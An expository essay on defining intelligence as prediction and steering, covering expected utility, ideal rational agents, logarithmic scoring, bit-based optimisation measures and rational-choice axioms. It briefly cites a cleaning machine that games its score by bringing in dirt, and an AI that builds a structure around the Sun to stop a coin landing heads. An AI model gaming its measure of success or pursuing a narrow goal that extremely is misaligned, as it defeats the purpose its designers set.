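# Intelligence as prediction and steering, and whether a perfectly rational agent is possible

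## Background: agents, predictions, goals and the best achievable outcome

Some definitions treat intelligence as the work of predicting the world accurately and using the predictions to steer it towards chosen outcomes. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a recent example. Taken to its limit, this definition suggests an ideal agent that always picks the action leading to the best outcome it could achieve. Economists and philosophers call a version of this ideal perfect rationality. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain.

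### The loop of observation and action

An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, count people, robots and software as agents. They also count an ordinary clock, but as a degenerate case, because it moves its hands without observing anything. They use the word as a tool for analysing systems, not to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

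A traveller has to drive to a town on the far side of some hills. The short road goes over a pass that snow sometimes blocks. The long road follows the valley and stays open in any weather. The state of the environment includes the amount of snow on the pass and the car's position at the fork. The traveller observes part of that state, such as the sky and a radio forecast, and acts by turning towards the pass. The action and the old state together produce a new state. The traveller observes part of this new state, perhaps a barrier across the road, and then acts again.

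Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) describe the same loop more formally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, using two functions for the environment. One takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state. The other takes a state and returns what the agent observes. Uncertainty enters through the observation function, because different states can produce the same observation. For example, a clear pass and a blocked one look alike from the bottom of the hill.

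A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for every history of observations and actions. "Take the pass whatever happens" is a policy. So is "ring the road office, then take the pass if it is open and the valley road if it is not". In principle, one could write any policy as a table with a row for each possible history. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would have about 35^100 entries. A policy can therefore exist as a mathematical object even if no machine could store or follow it.

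### Probabilities and utilities

The traveller cares about three outcomes: arriving by lunch, arriving by dinner, and spending the night in the car. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the traveller prefers it. Suppose the numbers are 10, 6 and 0, and that, based on the forecast, there is a 30% chance the pass is blocked.

| | Pass open (probability 0.7) | Pass blocked (probability 0.3) |
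|---|---|---|
| Take the pass | Arrive by lunch: 10 | Night in the car: 0 |
| Take the valley road | Arrive by dinner: 6 | Arrive by dinner: 6 |

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. For the two roads:

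EU(pass) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

EU(valley) = 1 × 6 = 6

So the traveller takes the pass and accepts a three in ten chance of a cold night.

Utilities must represent how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. On one set of utilities, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. On another set, which ranks the same three outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The unit and zero point of utilities are arbitrary, much as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit, so multiplying all the traveller's utilities by ten, or adding three to each, still leaves the pass with the higher expected utility.

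Contemporary decision theorists mostly use utility to record preferences, which may be entirely unselfish, rather than to measure money or pleasure. The utility function can also be external to the agent. Russell and Subramanian treat it as part of the problem that a designer sets. Russell and Norvig likewise leave the measure of success to an outside observer, and they warn about careless measures. If a cleaning machine is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever machine may score well by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up.

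Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret P(o | a). Evidential decision theorists take it to be the ordinary conditional probability, so that an action counts partly as evidence about the world, while causal decision theorists count only what the action would bring about. Both interpretations give the same probabilities here because the snow does not depend on which road the traveller picks. They can differ when something in the environment has already predicted the agent's choice.

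### Which part is prediction and which is steering

The probabilities in the example are predictions about what the traveller will observe, including what would follow from taking each road. Steering means using those probabilities and the utilities to pick the road that makes preferred outcomes more likely.

A change in either the forecast or the utilities can change the best choice. If the utilities stay the same but the chance of a blocked pass rises to 50%, the pass is worth 5 and the valley road is still worth 6, so the traveller should switch. (The two roads tie at 40%.) For a courier with the original forecast, carrying medicine that a patient needs by nightfall, arriving by lunch or by dinner is equally good, so the utilities become 10, 10 and 0. The pass is still worth 7, but the valley road is now worth 10. The courier and the first traveller have the same forecast but take different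 roads, and neither is making a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that good predictors with the same information tend to make similar predictions, because predictions can be checked against reality. Good steerers may still act differently from one another because they may be aiming for different outcomes.

In practice, prediction and steering depend on each other. Suppose the traveller can call the road office and learn for certain whether the pass is open, but the call takes time, which lowers utility by 0.5. With probability 0.7 the pass is open and the traveller arrives by lunch; with probability 0.3 it is closed and the traveller takes the valley road. Expected utility is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, or 8.3 after subtracting 0.5 for the call, compared with 7 for setting off over the pass without calling. The best policy therefore starts with an action taken only to improve a prediction.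 The information raises expected utility by 1.8, so the call is worth making only if the time it takes lowers utility by less than that.

### The ideal rational agent

An ideal rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given everything its observations support, with no limit on its computing. Russell and Subramanian state the condition for whole policies. Let the agent face a set of possible environments, each with a probability p(E), and let V(f, E) be the utility of the history that policy f produces in environment E. The value of the policy is then

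V(f) = Σ p(E) V(f, E)

and a perfectly rational agent has the policy with the highest value of all. The traveller faces two environments, one with a blocked pass and one without. "Always take the pass" is worth 7, "always take the valley road" 6, "ring, then take the pass regardless" 6.5, and "ring, then take the pass only if it is open" 8.3. An ideal agent in the traveller's seat would follow the last of these.

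The phrase "everything its observations support" rules out a traveller who hears a blizzard warning and refuses to believe it. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, raises this problem for any standard that depends on what agents actually believe. Under such a standard, agents could escape an obligation by rejecting an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence. The definition doesn't excuse avoidable ignorance either. Russell and Norvig consider someone who crosses a busy road without looking and so never observes the approaching truck. Crossing without looking was already too risky to have the highest expected utility, and an ideal agent would have looked first.

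Having no limit on computing hardly matters when choosing between two roads, but it matters a great deal in chess. A program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time long before it finished. The ideal agent has the best move ready when it must play.

The ideal also depends on the utility function, the actions available, the observations so far, and what the agent knew before observing anything. Two ideal agents with the same goal can act differently because one has seen more. Maximising expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

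### Best in hindsight and best on the evidence

"The best outcome it could achieve" can mean the best in hindsight or the best given the available evidence. Suppose the traveller can't call ahead, takes the pass despite a 30% risk of getting stuck, and gets stuck. The valley road was better in hindsight, by 6 to 0, but the pass was better on the evidence available at the fork, by 7 to 6. Someone who always knew the state of the pass without asking would average 8.8 over many such mornings. The gap between 7 and 8.8 is due to the traveller's ignorance, not irrationality.

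A perfectly rational agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome given its evidence, even though another action may turn out better. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. A pedestrian who could detect the falling door would have fared better but would not have been more rational. They add that no one could design an agent that always does what turns out best without a way to foresee the future. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that plans with a prior over all computable environments, is optimal in the same restricted sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent gets a higher expected reward under that prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

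People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated an experiment by Baron and Hershey with 692 online participants instead of the original 20. They also found that people tend to rate a decision more favourably when it happens to turn out well.

The best choice on the evidence can be one that is certain not to be best in hindsight, as a case about trapped miners shows. In the version in Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, 100 miners are in one of two shafts and flood water is coming. The rescuer can block one shaft but has no idea which one the miners are in. Blocking the right shaft saves all 100, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither saves 90 for certain. Guessing saves 50 on average, so if each life counts equally, blocking neither is clearly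 the better choice. Yet the rescuer knows in advance that it won't be the best choice in hindsight, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would have saved ten more.

Philosophers disagree about which of the two standards determines what someone ought to do. Kiesewetter discusses a case of Frank Jackson's in which a doctor has three drugs for a skin complaint. One is safe and will relieve it, one will cure it completely, and one will kill the patient, but she can't tell which of the last two is which. Objectivists hold that she ought to give the drug that cures, and that she is only blameless if she gives the safe one. Kiesewetter answers that this gives her no guidance, or terrible guidance, because she knows the safe drug is not the best one. His own view is that what she ought to do depends on her evidence, but this makes advice hard to explain. If a colleague who knows which drug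 cures tells her "you ought to give that one", the colleague seems to be right, even though the doctor's evidence up to then supported giving the safe drug.

### Three questions about the ideal

Arguments over the ideal rational agent often run three questions together:

1. Is the ideal free of contradiction?
2. Could anything realise it, or at least approximate it?
3. Is it the right standard for an agent that cannot realise it?

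The ideal of a perfectly rational agent seems consistent for the traveller at the fork. Its consistency is less obvious when the environment contains the agent itself, or a second agent that is predicting the first. Realising the ideal is easy with two roads and one phone call, but hard with a vast network of roads and an hour of daylight left. The question of which standard to use arises when the traveller cannot do the calculations in time. Perhaps they should come as close to the ideal choice as possible each morning, or perhaps they would do better with a simple rule, such as taking the valley road all winter, even though an ideal agent would sometimes break it.

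Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer another. A circle, for example, is well defined even though nobody has ever drawn a perfect one. This is also why different kinds of evidence bear on different questions. A proof from definitions can show that the ideal is consistent, that it is contradictory, or that no program could carry it out, but the proof applies to a real system only as far as its assumptions do. Physical limits, such as the speed of light and the energy needed to erase information, which Genewein and colleagues mention, restrict what anyone could build but don't change the definition of the ideal. Experiments show how particular systems behave under particular conditions, and so how close they come to the ideal there, but can't establish that the ideal is the right one to aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty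 predictions about many of the choices people make, and that this doesn't settle how they should choose.

Answering the third question requires a premise about standards as well as facts about agents. Russell and Subramanian argue that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. They conclude that perfect rationality is an inadequate foundation for artificial intelligence. This conclusion also assumes that a standard is useful only if some program can meet it. A person could accept everything they prove about machines and still reject that assumption, for instance by using the ideal to measure how far real agents fall short.

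## What the definitions say, and how prediction and steering are measured

Yudkowsky and Soares call anything intelligent that does the work of predicting and steering, however it works inside. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. The stock market predicts within a narrow field, because today's share prices are a decent guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish steers within a narrow field, because whatever a human opponent tries, the game tends to end with the human in checkmate.

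They add that others are welcome to define "intelligence" differently for other purposes. A definition offered on those terms can be more or less useful, but not true or false. One way to judge it is to compare it with rival definitions and see how precisely anyone can measure prediction and steering.

### Definitions built on achieving goals

Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he repeats at the end of *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Optimisation here means pushing the world into states that rank high in some preference ordering. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from bees, which build hives but not dams, and from Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could not stop someone from kicking its computer off the table. "Efficient" distinguishes people from natural selection, which produced both bees and beavers but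 needed billions of years of trial and error. The 2025 supplement's definition includes neither condition, so breadth and efficiency become matters of degree.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compares his phrase with 71 definitions collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg. He dismisses the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human parts. Several of the 18 from AI researchers are close to his own. Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they also turned this definition into a formula. "A wide range" corresponds to "cross-domain" in Yudkowsky's phrase, but their definition sets no condition on resources, so a program that tries every possibility on an enormous computer could count as highly intelligent. Ray Kurzweil's definition mentions limited resources,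 including time, but not breadth.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The words "computational part" exclude other things that help people achieve goals, such as strength and money. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training systems by reward, defends McCarthy's definition and adds that a system has a goal when an observer can understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. On this view, a thermostat has a goal for a householder, who understands it through the temperature it maintains, but not for a repairer, who has to think about the switch and the wiring.

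All of these definitions count what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. François Chollet objected to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given how much it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two players start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a given strength at chess after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, Chollet counts the first as more intelligent. Stockfish is superb at steering a chess game towards a win, but on Chollet's definition much of the credit would go to its programmers.

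### Prediction, with and without a benefit

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, chooses among definitions with four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had used them on the word "probability":

1. **Similarity:** The new definition should fit most existing uses of the word. Running speed would be a hopeless definition of intelligence. Some departure is fine, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.
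2. **Exactness:** Its terms should be clear and mean the same thing in each application, in this case to people and to machines.
3. **Fruitfulness:** It should lead to laws and measurements. Chen asks whether researchers can test it at reasonable cost and whether the test results match performance elsewhere.
4. **Simplicity:** This matters least, and mainly breaks ties.

An IQ score is exact and easy to obtain, but infants and animals can't take the test. Researchers have also built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, so a machine's high score may show little about what else it can do. Chen thinks learning efficiency is also an inadequate measure of intelligence, partly because a learner's efficiency changes from one stage of learning to the next.

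Of the candidates, the ability to predict does best on fruitfulness and simplicity. A prediction is easier to check than, for example, how well an animal has adapted to its environment. But prediction alone does badly on similarity. Chen considers two people who both predict rain. One takes an umbrella, and the other leaves it at home and gets wet. If intelligence were only prediction, the two would be equally intelligent, and a weather forecasting system might be more intelligent than either.

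Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction can be slow, as in planning a route to a museum, or fast, as in getting out of the way of a truck. Chen calls the capacity to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be. The benefit has to result from the prediction, so a lucky guess doesn't count. It can go to someone other than the agent, as when a person works hard for their family.

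This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, but "benefit" is less exact than "steering". The person who left the umbrella behind may enjoy walking in the rain, in which case getting wet was not a failure. Chen accepts that judgements of benefit are partly subjective and argues that the ordinary idea of intelligence is too.

Combining the two halves is a harder problem. Chen writes that someone who thinks of many possible actions but predicts poorly would still count as highly intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't say how much strength in one half offsets weakness in the other, though they do have a precise way to score prediction.

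### Why the logarithm rewards honest predictions

Suppose a program has to predict whether the sky will be blue, and on mornings like this one it is blue 80% of the time. A trainer could reward the program with whatever number it gives to the outcome that occurs. The program would then learn to give an enormous number to everything. Requiring the numbers to add up to 100% prevents this but leaves another problem. If q is the probability the program reports for blue, its average reward is

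0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

This rises steadily with q, so the program does best by claiming to be certain. Full confidence earns 0.80 on average, and an honest report of 80% earns only 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64 for the honest report, which omits the 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from mornings when the sky isn't blue.)

Now let the trainer reward the program with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average becomes

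0.8 log₂ q + 0.2 log₂(1 − q)

| Reported chance of blue | Average reward, bare probability | Average reward, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.76 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Honestly reporting 80% now gives the best average score. Raising the report to 90% gains 0.17 points on a blue morning but loses 1 point on any other, because it halves the probability left for "not blue". Since four mornings in five are blue, the change lowers the average score. Setting the slope of the average score to zero, with q as the reported probability, gives 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so q = 0.8. The same calculation shows that the honest report is best for any other true probability.

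Other scoring rules, such as one based on squared errors, also reward honesty. Unlike these rules, the logarithmic score gives the same total however the questions are divided, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a blue sky and 75% to dry ground if the sky is blue. Treated as one question, "blue and dry" gets 60%, and log₂ 0.6 = −0.74. Treated as two questions, the scores are −0.32 and −0.42, which also add up to −0.74. Developers use this score to train AI systems to predict, though the theory is much older.

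Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can score predictions objectively. That is right once someone has fixed the list of questions, but the score doesn't help anyone choose them. The traveller in the previous section faces a 30% chance that snow has blocked the pass. Ringing the road office raises the expected logarithmic score on the state of the pass from −0.88 to 0, and raises expected utility by 1.8 before subtracting the cost of the call. Asking the clerk how a coin landed would improve the score on that question by a full point but wouldn't raise the traveller's expected utility. A measure of prediction that reflects which questions are worth answering therefore needs some information about goals.

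### Acting to make predictions come true

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, has tried to explain action using prediction. In his theory of active inference, an organism keeps its surprise low over time. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the organism's model assigned to it, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Friston works with "free energy", an upper limit on surprise that is easier to calculate. An organism can reduce surprise by revising its model to fit the world, or by acting to bring the world closer to what the model predicts.

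Chen describes a student who leaves home expecting a 30-minute walk to class and finds after 20 minutes that she is only halfway. She can make her prediction accurate either by starting to run or by changing it to expect to be late. Chen objects that theories based only on prediction can explain how she knows she will be late, but not why she runs.

Critics have a stronger version of the same complaint, called the dark-room problem. If organisms only want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable happens in it. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the kind of creature. Evolution has given animals models in which they are usually warm, fed and moving about. If an animal's model assigns a probability of 99% to being fed and 1% to starving, its surprise is 0.01 when it is fed and 6.6 when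 it is starving. The animal would soon be starving in the dark room, so it leaves to avoid the larger surprise.

The reply deals with the dark room problem, but it uses "prediction" to mean both a forecast and a goal. A hiker lost without food should forecast hunger with near certainty. If her model still gives hunger a 1% probability, that is a bad forecast, though it may work well as a goal. Formal versions of active inference therefore use separate probabilities for what the agent expects to observe if it follows a policy and for what it prefers to observe. They describe goals in the mathematics of prediction, but the goals must still be specified separately, because accurate forecasting doesn't supply them.

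### Steering in bits

To measure steering, Yudkowsky starts from a preference ordering and a set of possible outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines the optimisation power behind an outcome as

bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and only 4 are at least as good as the one a system reached. Those 4 are 1/256 of the total, and 256 is 2⁸, so the system scores 8 bits. Each extra bit means that the share of outcomes at least as good is half as large. A one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9 bits.

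This version depends on how many outcomes someone chooses to list. Adding 1,024 irrelevant bad outcomes makes the target 4 in 2,048, or 9 bits, even though the system has done nothing different. One commenter gives the example of compressing the human genome. Searching among programs smaller than ten gigabytes, instead of smaller than one, probably doesn't change the difficulty, but it makes the search space vastly larger.

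*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces counting with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action:

bits = −log₂(default probability of an outcome at least as good)

If the 1,024 extra outcomes had no chance of happening by default, the score stays at 8. If one of them would have happened half the time, the score rises to 9, which is reasonable because the system has now avoided a real danger. But the default is hard to choose. A commenter points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default must already include much knowledge about which things are hard. It also can't be what an observer expects to happen, because anyone who knows the traveller is a competent driver expects them to reach the town, and reaching it would then score almost nothing.

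When an action has uncertain results, its score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the default is to pick a road by tossing a coin, the traveller has a 0.35 probability of arriving by lunch, 0.5 of arriving by dinner and 0.15 of spending the night in the car. Arriving by lunch then scores 1.51 bits, arriving by dinner 0.23 and spending the night in the car 0. Taking the pass therefore scores 0.7 × 1.51 = 1.06 bits, and taking the valley road scores 0.23.

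Bits measure how rare a good outcome is, not how hard it was to find. In the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a commenter called Toby imagines two tasks that both require a string of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only answers are all zeros and all ones, and a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so a solution scores fewer bits, yet writing a song is much harder than solving the first task, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky answers that the first task looks easy only because people spot the pattern immediately, and that it would be harder than the second for someone guessing at random and told only "right" or "wrong". He is right about random guessing, but in saying this he concedes that the score doesn't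 track how much intelligence a task requires, and he agrees that "impressiveness" needs a more complicated measure built on top of this one.

The discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) contains a similar objection, which compares subtraction with a famously hard problem in logic. If both are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of being right, a pocket calculator earns as many bits as a machine that can solve the hard problem quickly. Another critic objects that the measure gives the highest score to a program that mindlessly tries every possibility. The reply is that the measure scores the outcome a particular machine reaches, so an AI that spends a year searching and is smashed before it finishes scores nothing. The critic largely accepts this, provided that someone specifies the limits on time and computing.

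### Attempts to include utilities

An ordering of outcomes also leaves out how much better one is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* describes an AI that finds a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the human one but only slightly better. Commenters reply that the gain is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement. That answer works when outcomes are certain, but measuring in bits can favour the wrong action when they are uncertain.

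In the last section, a courier who had to deliver medicine by nightfall valued arriving by lunch and by dinner equally. Give the courier a very slight preference for lunch, so that dinner is worth 9.9 instead of 10:

| Utility of dinner | Expected utility: pass | Expected utility: valley | Bits: pass | Bits: valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the traveller) | 7 | 6 | 1.06 | 0.23 |
| 9.9 | 7 | 9.9 | 1.06 | 0.23 |
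| 10 (the courier) | 7 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

With dinner at 9.9, the valley road is clearly the better choice, but the pass scores over four times as many bits. The bits are the same as for the first traveller because the order of the outcomes is the same. With dinner at 10, the two arrivals tie, and the score for the pass drops suddenly. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses this point to distinguish agents from optimisation in general. For a ball rolling downhill, an ordering of heights is enough, but an agent choosing between gambles also needs to know how large the differences are.

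Utilities are hard to build into a measure because their unit and zero point are arbitrary, and the result must not depend on either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a measure that is meant to avoid this dependence. It measures every utility from the worst outcome, then finds the share of the default expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the logarithm of that share. For the traveller, the default total is 0.35 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5, of which arriving by lunch contributes 3.5. The share is 54%, so arriving by lunch scores 0.89 bits.

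Adding an outcome that can't happen, such as a dragon eating the car, with a utility of −1,000 puts all the other outcomes about 1,000 above the minimum. The share falls to 35%, and lunch scores 1.51 bits. The traveller's score therefore goes up under the definition in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, although the paper claims that such an outcome can make the score as low as one likes. The score approaches the one based on the ordering alone, because the differences between lunch, dinner and a night in the car are tiny compared with their distance from the minimum. Either way, the measure fails, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it.

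John Wentworth (2021) connects utility with bits in a different way. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, he argues that optimising a system means reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. The code gives short descriptions to outcomes with high utility. To build it, first turn the utilities into probabilities:

P(o) = 2^U(o) ÷ Σ 2^U(x)

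where the sum runs over all outcomes x. An efficient code uses −log₂ P(o) bits for outcome o, so the average description length for an action a is

L(a) = log₂ Σ 2^U(x) − EU(a)

The first term is the same for every action, so minimising the description length is the same as maximising expected utility. The traveller's code uses 0.09 bits for lunch, 4.09 for dinner and 10.09 for the night in the car. The average is 3.09 bits for the pass and 4.09 for the valley road. The difference of one bit equals the difference between their expected utilities, which are 7 and 6.

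*Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the equivalence but disputes that it measures anything new. Multiplying the traveller's utilities by ten raises the difference to ten bits without changing the preferences, so the bits are only units of utility. Wentworth's conversion still shows why active inference can write goals as probabilities. It turns any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into a probability distribution, but it does not make that distribution a forecast.

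Expected utility is enough for comparing actions under one known goal, but it can't compare two systems with different goals, because their utilities have no common unit. Yudkowsky's measure in bits can, but someone must first choose a default, and the measure ignores how much the outcomes matter. One commenter imagines an AI whose sole aim is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. If the AI vaporised the coin and then built a structure around the Sun to power endless checks that the coin was gone, it would still score only about one bit.

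### Wealth, knowledge and hands

Rich and powerful people also reach outcomes that would be unlikely by chance. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised this objection, and one offered a harder case in which a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world much further than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky replies that raw optimisation power was never meant to equal intelligence. His definition includes the word "efficient" because the bits should be divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, their ratios are the same, but Yudkowsky himself says in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the minds may not be equally well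 designed. He admits that the division is "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for ranking one system above another if it does better with the same resources.

That handles money fairly well. But the idiot's advantage began with knowing a password, and if a password counts as a resource, then perhaps Einstein's knowledge of physics does too. Chollet's definition suits this case better because it accounts for prior knowledge from the start, though applying it requires some way to measure how much each system knew.

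Physical abilities create the opposite problem. A chess program needs someone to move its pieces, and a brilliant mind that had cameras but no way to move or speak couldn't steer the world at all, so it would score zero bits. For the chess program, we can count announcing a move as its action and treat the person who moves the piece as part of the environment. The isolated mind needs a different answer because it has no actions. McCarthy's definition, which treats intelligence as only the computational part of achieving goals, suggests asking what the mind would achieve if it could act. Chen similarly compares people with AI agents that have senses and means of movement, so that missing equipment doesn't count against a machine. On this reading, bits measure how much steering took place on some occasion, and intelligence is a capacity that a system may have no chance to use.

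### Predictors without goals

A weather model can predict rain well without steering anything. A definition of intelligence as prediction and steering seems either to exclude such a model or to call it half intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares appear to accept the second answer, since they describe the stock market as predicting within its narrow field. They also argue that very good prediction needs steering. To predict the physical world, someone may have to work out a theory, design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. They count even choosing what to think about next as a kind of steering.

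The argument is strongest for a system that has to gather its own evidence. A weather model receives its data from satellites and ground stations, and the people who built those did the steering. A program that runs a fixed calculation doesn't choose what to compute next either, unless every step of a calculation counts as a choice, which would make the claim trivial. It is still plausible that a system able to predict far more than its designers understood would have to direct its own enquiries. It would then be steering towards better predictions, but we would need a further argument to show that it also had goals for the rest of the world.

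### Goals in the eye of the observer

The number of bits depends on a preference ordering, which nobody can observe directly. After any lottery draw, someone could claim that the machine was steering toward exactly those numbers and credit it with a remarkable feat. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggests testing a system against every possible goal and keeping the one on which it scores highest, but notes that every system's goal would then be to obey the laws of physics, which every system does perfectly.

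Yudkowsky's answer in *Measuring Optimization Power* is that describing a system as having a goal is worthwhile if stating the goal and the system's power, and then using them to predict what it will do, takes fewer words than describing the behaviour directly. The lottery machine fails this test because its supposed goal is as long as the list of numbers and doesn't help to predict the next draw. A coin that always lands heads also fails, since "it always lands heads" is shorter than any description that gives the coin a goal. Stockfish passes easily because "it is trying to win" predicts how the game will end, even though few people can predict its next move.

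He also treats a high score as evidence that some optimising process is at work. A commenter points out that this inference also depends on the score an optimiser would be expected to achieve. An outcome worth 10 bits would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries, but if any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a score of 10 is evidence that no optimiser was at work.

Yudkowsky and Sutton both hold that whether it helps to speak of goals depends partly on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person from the physics of their brain and might have no use for the idea that the person wants anything. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds this unacceptable, because nothing would be an optimiser to an observer who knew everything. Another replies that the measure is of how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present.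 Knowing that Stockfish is playing makes its win unsurprising, but doesn't change how rarely random moves would have won the same game. The number of bits is fixed once an ordering and a default are specified, so two observers can agree on a program's score even if they disagree about whether it "really" wants to win.

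## Arguments from axioms of rational choice

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to support dividing intelligence into prediction and steering. According to the rough paraphrase in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, anything that pursues some outcomes over others must either be inefficient or be well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. An inefficient agent wastes resources or passes up a free gain. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, so they apply the lesson to minds only to the extent that those minds do difficult tasks well.

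The theorem is about preferences that obey certain axioms, not about inefficiency. Showing that agents lose anything by breaking the axioms requires a separate argument.

### From preferences to a utility function

A lottery, in this theory, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The traveller who sets off over the pass takes a lottery with a 70% chance of arriving by lunch and a 30% chance of a night in the car. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms, which in words are:

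1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

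An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they match those of an expected utility maximiser with some utility function. We can find the traveller's utility for dinner by setting lunch at 10 and the night in the car at 0, then offering a choice between dinner for certain and a gamble that gives lunch with probability p and the car otherwise. The traveller prefers the gamble when p is close to 1, prefers dinner when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.6, dinner has a utility of 6.

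Independence then lets us replace dinner with that gamble wherever it occurs. Ringing the road office gave the traveller a 70% chance of lunch and a 30% chance of dinner. That is as good as a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% chance of lunch with a 12% chance of the car, so its utility is 8.8 before the cost of the call. The unit and zero point are still arbitrary, so any two utility functions for the same preferences are related by

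U′(o) = aU(o) + b, with a > 0

The preferences fix everything else about the utility function.

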